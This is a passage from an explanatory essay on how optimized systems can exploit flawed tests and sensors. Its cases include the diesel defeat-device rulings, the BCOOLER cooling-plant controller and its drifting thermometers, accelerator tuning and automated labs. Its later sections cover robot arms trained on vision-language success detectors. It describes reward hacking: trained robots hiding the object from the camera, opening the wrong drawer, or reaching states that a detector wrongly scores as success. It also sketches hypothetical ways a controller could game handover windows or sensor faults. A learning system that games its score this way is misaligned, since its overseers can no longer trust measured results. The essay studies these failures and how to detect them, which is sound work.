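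The owners argued that the controls should work on the road much as they do in the test, at any temperature from −15 to 40 °C. The only exceptions would be when the engine was starting up or when a change was needed both to protect the engine and to keep the car safe. Cockerill objected that even a tiny, momentary reduction in the controls at −10 °C would then be illegal, and that practically every car of the period might contain a defeat device. Some manufacturers argued that the law banned only true cheating. Others said that regulators should weigh all pollutants together, since less NOx can mean more carbon dioxide. Cockerill thought that the manufacturers' approach, taken to its limit, would let them do almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

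She adopted the narrower reading. A defeat device must sense at least one feature of the test or its boundaries, and its objective purpose must be to make the emission controls work better when it senses a test than they do on the road. Weaker controls outside the test are not enough. On this basis she dismissed every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan. Three of the 20 sample cars, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models, did contain a prohibited device, as the claimants' lawyers Leigh Day (2026) reported.

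Constable (2026), in a later judgment in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, summarises how the Mercedes device altered the car's control of its coolant temperature. The device operated in the air temperatures, oil temperatures and air pressures of the laboratory test, and its timer ran slightly longer than the test. Mercedes's expert had no credible explanation for this design. The company removed the device with a software update in December 2015.

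The Peugeot-Citroën device split the main injection of fuel into two. Its main purpose, reducing noise and soot, was legitimate. But it switched on under conditions that coincided with the most demanding part of the laboratory test, and a timer then limited its use. In the road tests it ran for only one second. Cockerill found that its design gave the greatest benefit in the test, and held that it was a defeat device.

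The Court of Justice of the European Union has read the same words more broadly. In *CLCV* (December 2020), it ruled that a device that detects the test and improves emission control during it is a defeat device, even if the same improvement sometimes occurs on the road. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), it ruled that Volkswagen software that kept emissions within the limits only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres was also a defeat device. It reasoned that normal use means the driving conditions usual in the EU, and that the regulation exists to protect the environment. Manufacturers can justify such a device only if it prevents an immediate risk of engine damage that would make the car dangerous to drive. Even then, they cannot justify one that would operate for most of the year.

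*CLCV* was decided just before EU rulings stopped binding English courts. *GSMB Invest* was decided afterwards, and Cockerill declined to follow it. She concluded that it rested on a factual error by the referring court and that its legal reasoning had material flaws, according to the law firm Clifford Chance in *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026). She also held that the English court had better evidence for deciding what the regulation meant, according to Fountain Court (2026), the chambers of Peugeot-Citroën's barristers. The EU court had worked from a short statement of facts, whereas the experts' reports in London ran to more than 10,000 pages. That is a good reason to trust her account of how the engines worked, but a weaker reason to prefer her view of how much pollution the lawmakers meant to allow.

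Cockerill also set out what she would have found on a broader reading. By the claimants' count, 12 of the 20 sample cars would then have contained a prohibited device. At a hearing in late July, the claimants said they intended to appeal, but they had not yet applied for permission when Constable ruled on August 7. He postponed the trial on damages, due to start on October 26, for every lead manufacturer except Mercedes. Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën's owner, Stellantis, were also considering appeals.

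### Gaming a test and tuning for it

Engines need different settings in different conditions. The expert evidence at the trial established that they need less exhaust gas recirculation in the cold to keep combustion stable, and that this can matter even at 5 °C. Such a setting is hard to tell from one that exists only to pass the test.

Suppose three hypothetical cars each emit 70 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory at 23 °C and 400 on the road at 8 °C. The first recognises the test's speed pattern, as Volkswagen's cars did. The other two cut exhaust recirculation below 15 °C, the second because its engineers knew that the test never gets that cold, and the third because its engineers were worried about soot clogging a valve. The cars differ in design or intent, but their laboratory results and road emissions are the same.

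Under Cockerill's reading, the first car has a defeat device and the third does not. The second probably has one, but only if somebody can prove why the engineers chose 15 °C. Under the EU rulings, all three have one, since 8 °C is a normal temperature in Europe and the EU court does not accept clogging as an excuse. The English approach protects engineers who made an honest compromise, but it also benefits firms that keep no record of their reasons.

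A legal test based on purpose can also prohibit a device whose effect nobody has proved. Leigh Day reported that Cockerill was not persuaded that the Mercedes device had changed NOx levels in practice in the car tested. The device was illegal because of its purpose. A thermal window that doubles emissions every winter matters more for air quality, whatever its purpose.

Looking only at effects has its own problem, because a reduction has to be measured against a baseline. In an earlier English case, Volkswagen argued for comparing a car's road emissions with and without the software, not with its emissions in the test. The judge, Mr Justice Waksman, rejected this because the clean setting operated only in the test. He also refused to let savings in other pollutants offset the extra NOx. In the French investigation behind *CLCV*, an expert estimated that running the recirculation valve on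 the road as in the test would have cut NOx by about half, especially in town, but raised carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and carbon dioxide by only about 5 percent.

The distinction is harder to make when nobody chose the setting for a reason. Engine software has tens of thousands of adjustable values. If engineers, or a search program, adjust them only to improve the laboratory result, they will keep whatever helps between 20 and 30 °C and have no reason to notice what happens at 8 °C. The second car's threshold could arise this way without anyone intending to cheat. A court would then find no purpose behind the threshold, but a road test on a cold morning would still measure 400 milligrams.

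## Controlling equipment from sensors that drift or lose the signal

A program that runs a cooling plant relies on its sensors every few minutes to show how much energy the plant is using, whether the water is cold enough and what the last adjustment achieved. If a sensor drifts, the program will adjust the plant to suit the false reading.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a reinforcement-learning program that DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested on two working cooling plants. One plant served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. People depended on both plants, so the test was also a deployment.

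### How BCOOLER chose its settings

Many large buildings cool their air with chilled water. The water absorbs heat from the building, and machines called chillers transfer that heat to a second loop of water, which releases it outdoors through cooling towers. Hand-written rules normally determine how many chillers, pumps and towers run and at what temperatures.

BCOOLER's reward for each five-minute step was the negative of the energy the plant had used. On its own, this would favour switching the plant off, so the team also set 59 limits on BCOOLER's actions and 24 on sensor readings, such as a maximum temperature for the water leaving the plant. BCOOLER could guarantee that its actions stayed within their limits, because it chose them, but it could only predict the sensor readings. At each step it did the following:

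1. It listed up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected the limits on actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the plant's energy use for each combination, as well as the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor would show over the next 15 minutes.
3. It added a safety margin, which grew with the disagreement between the ten networks, and discarded every combination that would then break a limit.
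4. From the rest, it usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. About 5 percent of the time it tried a promising but less certain one, to collect new data.

The team retrained the networks every day. Warmer water generally takes less energy to produce, so the last step tends to raise the water temperature until the sensor reading reaches its limit. The actual water temperature then depends on how accurate that sensor is.

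### What the trial measured

Weather and occupancy strongly affect a building's energy use, so a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Luo and colleagues instead let BCOOLER and Trane's rules run each plant on alternate days for three months. They dropped the first two hours after each handover, because the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within the same band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by its number of hours.

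Suppose BCOOLER saves 10 percent in mild weather at low load and 5 percent in hot weather at high load. If 60 percent of the hours are mild and 40 percent are hot, the overall saving is 8 percent. The actual savings were about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other.

This is good evidence that BCOOLER used less energy than the rules, especially as the rules had been improved shortly before the trial. It is weaker evidence of savings over a whole year, since the trial covered only part of the year and BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low load.

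A controller could also game the two-hour exclusion rule by letting the water warm up just before a handover, so that the other controller had to use energy cooling it again during hours that didn't count. BCOOLER looked only 15 minutes ahead, so it had little chance of learning to do this, but a controller that planned a day ahead might.

Luo and colleagues also report that occupants were as comfortable as before. Their evidence is that BCOOLER kept the sensor readings within the limits about as often as the rules did. But BCOOLER chose its settings to satisfy those same readings, so they are not an independent check. Temperature and humidity readings taken in the rooms with instruments that BCOOLER didn't use would have been stronger evidence.

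### Two thermometers that disagree

Luo and colleagues give an example in an appendix. Each chiller uses its own thermometer to reach the temperature that the controller sets. A master thermometer in the shared supply pipe determines whether the water is within its limit, which was 45°F in this case. The two sensors are close together and should usually agree, but the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher.

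When the controller set the chiller to 45°F, the master sensor showed 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because BCOOLER had corrected for a badly calibrated sensor and stopped cooling the water more than necessary.

That is right if the chiller's sensor reads high. But the same 2°F difference would appear if the chiller's sensor were accurate and the master sensor read low:

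| | Chiller sensor reads 2°F high | Master sensor reads 2°F low |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller reading | 47°F | 47°F |
| Master reading | 45°F | 45°F |
| True water temperature | 45°F | 47°F |
| Within the limit? | Yes | No |

Both sensors could also be wrong. If the chiller's sensor reads 1°F high and the master sensor 1°F low, the water is at 46°F. More generally, if the master sensor shows 45°F and reads b degrees too low, the true temperature is 45 + b, and comparing the two sensors can't determine b because it gives only the difference between their readings. BCOOLER's networks predict readings from other readings, so they can learn the 2°F difference perfectly without containing any information about which sensor is wrong.

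Luo and colleagues have some evidence that chiller sensors drift. They plot one chiller's readings against those in the shared pipe, and the relationship jumps at the point where someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't show which sensor was wrong in the 47°F example.

An engineer could find out which sensor is wrong by putting a third, freshly calibrated thermometer into the shared pipe next to the master sensor. If it showed 45°F, the chiller's sensor would be at fault, and if it showed 47°F, the master sensor would be. The engineer could also test the master sensor in a mixture of ice and water, which is at 32°F. If the sensor reads 2°F low, it would show 30°F.

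The difference stays at 2°F whatever BCOOLER does, so the available evidence points to a faulty sensor rather than a gamed one. Optimization can still make the fault more harmful. Suppose the master sensor reads 2°F too low. The error does no harm if the chiller is set to 45°F and relies on its own accurate sensor, because the water is still delivered at 45°F. But a controller that raises the temperature until the master sensor shows 45°F delivers water at 47°F. If each extra degree saved 1.5 percent of the plant's energy, the trial would record a 3 percent saving that came from breaking the limit. Luo and colleagues mention "instances" of the 47°F setting but do not say how much of the overall saving came from them.

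Repairing the sensor also causes a temporary problem. Whichever of the two sensors a technician corrects, a chiller setting of 47°F will now give a master reading of 47°F, and the controller has to learn to go back to 45°F. BCOOLER collected only about 300 records a day, while a month of training data held roughly 10,000, so one day of correct readings was a small share of what it learned from. As a safeguard, the plant returned to Trane's rules if a reading went past its limit by more than a tolerable amount.

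Other faults would get past that safeguard. Luo and colleagues found missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors that used different units from the limits. If a limit of 45 is in Fahrenheit but the sensor reports Celsius, water at 50°F is above the limit but gives a reading of 10, so the limit never takes effect. A master sensor stuck at 44°F would be just as dangerous. The networks would learn that no setting affects the reading, so the controller could choose whichever setting used the least energy, and the safeguard, which relies on the same sensor, would not respond. The team repaired or removed bad data before training and ran automatic checks during operation, but they caught some faults only by watching BCOOLER closely.

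### Using a heat balance to find the bad sensor

When no third thermometer is available, engineers can use conservation of energy to check the sensors. The heat that a chiller sends to the cooling towers must equal the heat it takes from the chilled water plus the energy its compressor uses. Engineers can calculate each of these amounts from different sensors and see whether they add up.

American engineers measure cooling in tons, each roughly 3.5 kilowatts. Water flowing at F gallons per minute that changes temperature by D degrees Fahrenheit carries about F × D / 24 tons of heat. Take a hypothetical chiller with the same two conflicting thermometers:

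| Reading | Value |
|---|---|
| Chilled water flow | 1,200 gallons per minute |
| Chilled water entering | 57°F |
| Chilled water leaving, by the chiller's sensor | 47°F |
| Chilled water leaving, by the master sensor | 45°F |
| Compressor power | 350 kilowatts, or 100 tons |
| Flow to the cooling towers | 1,440 gallons per minute |
| Temperature rise in that flow | 10°F |

The water going to the towers carries 1,440 × 10 / 24 = 600 tons of heat. The compressor adds 100 of them, so the other 500 must come from the chilled water. If the chilled water leaves at 47°F, it has cooled by 10°F and lost 1,200 × 10 / 24 = 500 tons, which matches. If it leaves at 45°F, it has lost 600 tons, which is 100 too many. The master sensor is therefore probably wrong, and the plant is breaking its limit. If the water going to the towers had warmed by 11.7°F instead, it would carry about 700 tons, and the chiller's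 sensor would probably be the wrong one.

The result depends on the accuracy of the other sensors. An error of 1.7°F in the temperature rise on the tower side would be enough to make the wrong thermometer look faulty. If the other thermometers are typically off by 0.3°F and the flow meters by 2 percent, with independent errors, the balance will typically be off by about 33 tons. The two explanations are 100 tons apart, so a single balance would identify the right one about 14 times out of 15. Averaging many balances reduces random errors but doesn't remove a fixed error in one of the instruments.

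A balance can also miss an error in the most important reading, the compressor's power use. If the power meter read 20 percent low, the compressor would seem to use 80 tons instead of 100. The balance would probably not reveal that 20-ton discrepancy, because it is smaller than the typical error. Yet it would make a controller rewarded for saving energy look much better than it was. The electricity supplier's meter would be a better check.

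A simpler check is to run each chiller alone and compare its sensor with the master sensor. If all three chiller sensors read 2°F above the master, one bad master sensor is more likely than three chiller sensors with the same error, unless a technician calibrated all three against the same faulty instrument. This is a form of voting among sensors. Luo and colleagues suggest building physical relationships between sensors into future versions of BCOOLER, mainly so that it can learn from less data.

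### Oxygen probes in boilers

Boilers have a similar problem, but the position of the sensor causes it. A boiler needs slightly more air than its fuel can use. With too little air, the fuel burns incompletely, and with too much, heat is carried up the chimney. Operators estimate the excess air using an oxygen probe in the exhaust gas.

Many boilers use a fan to draw the exhaust out, and the suction also pulls outside air in through leaks in the ducts. A probe beyond a leak then measures more oxygen than there is in the furnace. Power Magazine points out that one probe cannot reveal a leak upstream of it without a second measurement. With two probes, engineers can estimate the leak by a mass balance:

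leakage in percent = 90 × (O₂ downstream − O₂ upstream) / (20.9 − O₂ downstream).

If the downstream probe reads 3 percent oxygen and one near the furnace reads 1 percent, the leakage is 90 × (3 − 1) / (20.9 − 3), or about 10 percent. The 20.9 is the percentage of oxygen in ordinary air, and the factor 90 comes from tests. A controller that held the downstream reading at an apparently adequate 3 percent would be running the furnace at 1 percent.

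*UFC 3-430-11*, a set of design criteria for American military boiler plants, tells designers to put the oxygen probe as close to the furnace as practical and not to control the combustion air with an oxygen analyser alone. But probes near the furnace can foul. In Emerson's *Optimizing operations with correct O2 probe placement in coal fired stoker boilers*, an engineering firm advises a plant to move its probe closer to the furnace because of leaks, and the operator replies that the plant had already tried this and the probes fouled within months.

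An optimizer could exploit such a leak. Suppose its reward favours a low supply of combustion air, and a limit requires the probe to show at least 3 percent oxygen. It could cut the air to the furnace and increase the suction, so that air leaking in kept the reading at 3 percent. Some plants also optimize readings estimated by a model, and there the optimizer may choose settings where the model's estimates are better than the true values. *Combustion Optimization with Inferential Sensing* (Havlena, Findejs and Pachner, 2002) describes an optimizer, designed to be cautious, that used modelled carbon monoxide and NOx emissions to set the air supply of a coal-fired boiler.

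These sources document the weakness, but none reports an optimizer exploiting it. A brief search found no first-hand industrial report of this happening with boilers. The search did not cover the estimated readings, or "soft sensors", that refineries use.

Simulations show that learning programs can exploit faulty motion sensors. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulates a robot with a sensor designed to fail when the robot moves fast and hits the ground hard. When the sensor fails, the robot receives a bonus of ten times the contact force. A standard learning algorithm trained with this bonus did worse at the real task than the same algorithm trained without it.

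### When the beam leaves the screen

Some sensors give no useful reading in certain conditions. In *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023) studied this while tuning ARES, an electron accelerator in Hamburg, using both a physical experiment and simulations.

The task was to adjust five magnets until the electron beam had a chosen position and size. The beam makes a spot glow on a screen, and a camera photographs an area of about 8 by 5 millimetres. A program fits a bell-shaped curve to the spot to calculate the beam's horizontal and vertical position and size. The optimizer adjusts the magnets to reduce the average difference between these four values and their targets. If the magnets steer the beam out of the camera's view, the program still calculates a position and size, but they are false.

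Kaiser and colleagues compared two optimizers. The first, Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict how good untried settings will be and how uncertain each prediction is, and then tries the most promising setting. It starts each tuning session with almost no information. The second is a neural network trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, in six million simulated steps. It takes in the beam measurements and the current magnet settings, and outputs a change to those settings.

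The Bayesian model used false readings taken when the beam was off the screen. When the score measured only the difference from the target, the model predicted good scores in regions where the beam was off the screen, and the search moved towards them. The researchers fixed this by adding 10 to the score when the beam was visible to the camera and subtracting 10 when it wasn't. The rest of the score is logarithmic, so a false reading would have to appear hundreds of millions of times closer to the target than a real one to score as well.

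The penalty discourages losing the beam, but it doesn't indicate which way to steer to get it back. Once the beam was off the screen, Bayesian optimization made many nearly arbitrary changes until the beam reappeared by chance. The trained network usually recovered it within a few steps, although its training had never included false readings. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that the network could estimate the beam's position from the magnet settings.

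They measured the effect of the limited view in 300 simulated trials. In the table, a trial has "settled" if its best result stopped improving by more than 20 micrometres, which is the accuracy of the real screen. Centring means aligning the incoming beam with the focusing magnets beforehand, so that the beam is less likely to leave the screen.

| Simulated conditions | Bayesian optimization: median error | Settled | Trained network: median error | Settled |
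|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited screen, beam not centred | 45 µm | 99.7% | 4 µm | 100% |
| Real screen size, beam not centred | 38 µm | 83.3% | 4 µm | 99.3% |
| Real screen size, beam centred | 23 µm | 97.0% | 4 µm | 99.7% |

The limited screen did not worsen Bayesian optimization's typical result, but about one trial in six now failed to settle. The trained network was hardly affected. On the real accelerator, the researchers centred the beam at the start of each measurement day, because Bayesian optimization might otherwise have taken too long to find it. The median error over 22 real trials was 24 micrometres for the network and 44 for Bayesian optimization, and the network did better in 13 of them. Kaiser and colleagues estimate from the simulations that without centring, these results would have been 5 to 33 percent worse for the network and 12 to 121 percent worse for Bayesian optimization.

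The optimizer here was misled and did not game its score. With the penalty in place, an invisible beam lowered the score, so the optimizer could not benefit from losing the beam. Even before the penalty was added, the search went wrong because its model had learned from false data and predicted good results in the wrong place. Kaiser and colleagues report no run that ended with a high score and an invisible beam, and neither optimizer ever left the beam worse than it had been at the start.

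A builder should still assume an optimizer could exploit the blind spot. If false readings happened to score well and carried no penalty, a search that kept its highest-scoring setting could choose one that hid the beam. Recording whether the beam is visible separately from its size and position prevents this.

### What automated laboratories do with failed readings

Automated laboratories often use Bayesian optimization to choose their next experiment. Some experiments produce no usable number, and *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the system must then decide whether to retry, adjust its procedure or avoid similar experiments. The laboratory can drop the result, record a bad score in its place or repeat the measurement, and the right choice depends on why the reading failed.

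Suppose a laboratory makes a mixture ten times and gets a score of 70 five times and no reading the other five. The worst score for any mixture so far is 20. If the readings are missing because the camera failed, the mixture should score 70. If they are missing because the ingredients didn't mix, half the batches are useless, and it is fairer to count each of those as 20, for an average of 45.

| Treatment of the failures | Average | If the camera failed | If the mixture failed |
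|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 70 | correct | too high |
| Count each as 20 | 45 | too low | fair |
| Repeat until there is a reading | 70 | correct, but takes more runs | too high |

Dropping failures from the data also wastes information. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a search may keep proposing conditions that cannot produce the material, because its data doesn't show that they failed. When failures are dropped, a controller scored on its average reading could raise that average by making the sensor fail whenever a bad reading was due. Dropping records during software training can create the same incentive.

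Recording a bad score removes that incentive, but someone has to decide how bad the score should be. Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, compared different failure scores on two artificial problems. Counting each failure as 0 gave faster early progress than counting it as −1 on one problem, but −1 worked much better on the other. They therefore proposed using the worst score observed so far, which needs no tuning. This gave quick early progress on both problems, although a fixed −1 gave a better final result on one of them.

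They then used the rule in a physical experiment to grow thin films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide used in electronics. They judged each film by the ratio of its electrical resistance at room temperature to its resistance near absolute zero. Purer films have a higher ratio. One of the first five attempts didn't form the material, so the researchers gave it a score of 13.1, the lowest among the successes. After 35 runs they reached 80.1, the highest ratio reported for films of this kind. All the physical runs used the same rule, so the result shows that it can work but not that it beats the alternatives. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) applies the same rule in another automated film-growing laboratory.

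In both laboratories, a missing score mostly meant that the growing conditions were bad. Treating missing scores the same way can cause trouble when an instrument is at fault, as it did in a physical experiment in *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent built on language models set up and supervised a Bayesian search for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at 65°, give or take 1°. A robotic system prepared each mixture, and software measured the angle from a camera image.

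The search program recorded every failure as 180°, which is 115° from the target, while the best of the starting mixtures missed the target by 6.4°. The first failure was a mixture with 60 percent ethanol, which the equipment could not prepare because its maximum was about 50 percent. The next eight suggestions all stayed below 20 percent ethanol. Later, two measurements failed for mixtures with 30 to 36 percent ethanol, close to the best results so far. The mixtures were fine, but the light behind the droplet had shifted slightly and the software could no longer find the droplet's outline. The program still recorded 180° for both, which steered the search away from the most promising region.

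According to the paper's detailed account, the experimentalist traced the measurement failures to the light, although the summary credits the AI agent with identifying and correcting a measurement failure. Nobody told the agent the cause during the search. When it reviewed the results, the agent noticed that the program should have treated failed measurements as missing. It proposed a new search that kept the 18 valid results, retried a failed measurement up to twice and left the result blank if both retries failed.

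The best angle fell from 71.4° at the start to 68.1° in the new search, and a final mixture that the agent chose on its own reached 67.8°. This was still outside the target range, and the agent concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach 65°. No measurement failed during the new search, so the retry rule was never used.

Repeating a measurement can introduce bias if the laboratory repeats only disappointing results and keeps the better reading. If an instrument's random error is typically 2°, the better of two readings of the same mixture will, on average, look about 1.1° better than the truth. Möller and colleagues' rule avoids most of this bias because the laboratory repeats only measurements that returned no number. A laboratory that also wants to check surprising results should repeat some good ones as well as bad ones, and average the readings.

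A number can also be wrong without any error message. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, give the example of a pump that carries out its command while nobody knows how much liquid it delivered. Möller and colleagues had a similar problem in a second physical experiment, in which their agent ran a chemical reactor for five days. In the first run, the measured yield was exactly zero, and the system marked the analysis as successful. Either the reaction had made no product, or the software had failed to detect it.

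When the operator asked the agent to investigate, it retrieved the raw spectrum. It confirmed that the instrument had completed all 32 planned scans, and it found a strong signal from another compound, which showed that the instrument could detect something. The region where the product should have appeared contained only background noise. The zero was therefore probably real, so it stayed in the data. The agent also set the program to stop after five zeros in a row, since a long run would point to a broken instrument.

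## Deciding whether a robot has finished its task

No instrument can measure whether a robot arm has put a mug on a shelf in the way a thermometer measures the temperature in a cooling plant's pipe. Training an arm to do this task therefore requires a success detector, a program that uses sensor data, usually camera images, to classify each attempt as a success or a failure. When the arm learns by reinforcement learning, the detector's output is its reward, so a false positive, meaning a failure classified as a success, rewards the arm for failing.

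### Where the reward comes from

The simplest detectors are switches and gripper sensors. A magnetic switch can show that a drawer is shut. The gap between a gripper's fingers shows whether they have closed on something, because an empty gripper closes completely. These sensors are cheap, and each detects one narrow condition well. But the gap doesn't show whether the gripper is holding the mug or the sponge next to it, and each new task may need a new switch.

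An image classifier is more flexible because it can judge any result the camera can see. People photograph the finished task and various failures, then train a neural network to estimate the probability that a new image shows success. Each classifier works for only one task, and it has learned to reject only the kinds of failure in the photographs.

The newest detectors are vision-language models, neural networks trained on images and text. The model receives an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and frames from a video of the attempt. It returns a score, either once at the end or for every frame. Robotics researchers want these models to work because nobody has to take new photographs for a new task or watch thousands of attempts.

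### Why training finds the detector's mistakes

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts, and a detector recognises 95 percent of successes but wrongly passes 2 percent of failures. In 10,000 attempts, the arm succeeds 100 times and fails 9,900 times. The detector rewards 95 of the successes and 198 of the failures, so about 68 percent of the 293 rewarded attempts are failures.

The share of rewarded attempts that are failures depends heavily on how often the arm already succeeds. If it succeeded 20 percent of the time, the share would be only about 8 percent. For the arm that succeeds 1 percent of the time, getting the share below 10 percent would require a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent.

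The 2 percent is also an average over the arm's failures before training, and training changes the mix of failures. Suppose all 198 false positives came from one behaviour, in which the gripper hovers in front of the object and hides the gap between them, and the detector always counts this as a success. If the arm learned to repeat its rewarded attempts in the same proportions, it would then succeed 32 percent of the time and hover 68 percent of the time. The detector would pass every failure, and the measured success rate would be 98 percent. In percentage points, the measured improvement M is 95, the true improvement V is 31 and the error e is 64.

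A missed success does less damage. It slows learning, but the arm gains nothing by producing more of them.

A detector that checks every frame and stops at the first apparent success is more likely to pass a failed attempt. If each of 20 frames had an independent 2 percent chance of a false positive, a failed attempt would pass 33 percent of the time. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but builders should still measure false positives per attempt rather than per image.

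### The claw and the classifiers that followed

The best-known example comes from a simulation in which Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents from human judgements. People compared pairs of short video clips, a neural network learned to predict their preferences, and the agent learned to score well with that network. In a grasping task, the simulated claw moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The people judging the clips saw one view with few clues to depth and mistook this for a grasp, and the network learned their mistake. The researchers added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

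Classifiers have a related weakness, because a robot arm that is learning soon produces views unlike any of the training photographs, and the classifier's output on them is little better than a guess. VICE, a method that Fu and colleagues published in 2018, keeps retraining the classifier with the states the robot visits as examples of failure, including any poses that fooled the classifier. But once the robot starts to succeed, VICE labels those successes as failures too.

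Singh and colleagues (2019) used this idea on a real robot arm and added human feedback. The robot occasionally showed a person an image to label as success or failure, so the person labelled only a small fraction of what the robot did. SERL, a software package released in 2024 for training real robot arms, includes both classifier rewards and VICE.

### Misjudged attempts on a real arm

Vision-language models make mistakes that a person would spot at once. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, show three real attempts that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, scored from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion:

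- An arm that should have pulled out a drawer missed the handle and collapsed beside it. The drawer stayed shut, and the model gave 5.
- The arm pulled the drawer open, and the model gave 2.
- The arm held a toy monkey above the towel it should have put it on, and the model gave 5.

The researchers then asked the model to describe the first video. It correctly identified the box, the handle and the cans in the background, but it also said that the gripper's fingers closed around the handle and pulled, which had not happened.

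Lee and colleagues also trained a real WidowX arm on these two tasks with three sources of reward: a person who judged every attempt, the Gemini model, and RoboReward, a detector they had trained on about 45,000 scored robot videos. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
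| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

This physical experiment is good evidence that the choice of detector matters, though 20 trials give only rough percentages. It doesn't show that the arm gamed the Gemini model, because missed successes would also have slowed its learning.

The team compared 22 models on 2,831 real attempts by their average error on the five-point scale. RoboReward came first with 0.67, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came eleventh with 0.91. In simulated training, detectors with smaller errors generally produced better robots. But the average doesn't distinguish frequent small errors from rare large ones. A detector that is one point off in half of all attempts has the same average error, 0.5, as one that is perfect in seven attempts out of eight and gives a complete failure 5 instead of 1 in the eighth. The second detector is far easier for a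 learning robot to exploit.

### Perceived and true success

Testing whether robots exploit such errors requires comparing the detector's score with what really happened after training. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 40 tasks, such as opening a window, pressing a button or picking up a can. Six tasks used real Franka arms, and the rest were spread across four simulators. Each robot started with random movements, and its only reward was the progress that a model estimated from the video. Perceived success was the highest progress the model reported during an attempt, and true success was the highest real reward the robot reached, both averaged over attempts.

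When GPT-5 or a Gemini model supplied the reward, most failed training runs ended with high perceived success and low true success, because the robots had found positions that the model wrongly scored as progress. SOLE-R1, the team's own model, writes a short explanation of what has changed and then gives its estimate. When training with SOLE-R1 failed, perceived success was usually low too, which means the robot had learned too little rather than gamed the score.

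Robots reached at least 50 percent true success on 24 of the 40 tasks with SOLE-R1, compared with 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. The researchers also sorted the errors in 100 attempts by hand. In 42 percent of GPT-5's cases, the main error was reporting a success that the images contradicted, compared with 38 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 35 percent for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 9 percent for SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34 percent, was missing a brief contact or a small change, such as a button going down.

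These totals combine real and simulated robots and are mostly evidence about the simulated ones. On the real arms, the researchers trained once per task and typically tested the result in ten attempts. There, SOLE-R1 received images from a shoulder camera and a wrist camera and scored all 20 frames, while GPT-5 and Gemini received only the shoulder camera's images and scored 10.

Robots trained with detectors that score a video without writing an explanation, including RoboReward and the newer Robometer, almost never succeeded except on a few tasks in one simulator. Yet in other experiments, both detectors considerably improved the performance of real robot arms. This is probably partly because those arms started with a trained policy, the network that turns camera images into movements, and already succeeded some of the time. A robot making random movements almost never succeeds, so nearly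 every reward it receives early on is a mistake.

### A fault that passed from one detector to the next

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a real Franka arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. After about 10,000 steps, or roughly 40 minutes, the arm's success rate rose from 20 percent to 85 percent with Robometer as the detector and to 55 percent with RoboReward. On a two-part task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on the pot, Robometer raised the success rate from 20 to 70 percent, while RoboReward left it at 20.

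Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving its top score when the arm did something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. RoboReward also determined when an attempt was over, so these false positives ended attempts early and rewarded the arm for the wrong action. This is direct evidence that a detector's false positives can teach a physical robot the wrong thing.

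RoboReward's training should have guarded against this. Lee and colleagues had paired videos of successful attempts with instructions the robot had not carried out, so that the model would learn to give low scores when the robot did the wrong task. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer in a similar way, setting the correct progress to zero whenever the video and the instruction did not match. When they gave Robometer two videos of different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 98 percent of the time.

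Seven months later, *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from BCOOLER's, showed that Robometer had the same fault. The team used Robometer to train simulated arms to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer stood partly open. They then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm without further training. The real cabinet, cameras and drawer positions matched the simulation at full size. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer further out without opening the middle one.

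| Reward during training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True position of the middle drawer | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's score made the arm better at its task, but wrong-drawer failures rose by more than successes did in simulation and nearly tripled on the real arm. Training on the true drawer position raised success without much change in wrong-drawer failures, so Robometer's reward was responsible for the increase. Each row for the real arm covers 120 trials. The difference of 14 percentage points between the two rewards is unlikely to be chance, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 points. RoboReward caused the same problem in simulation.

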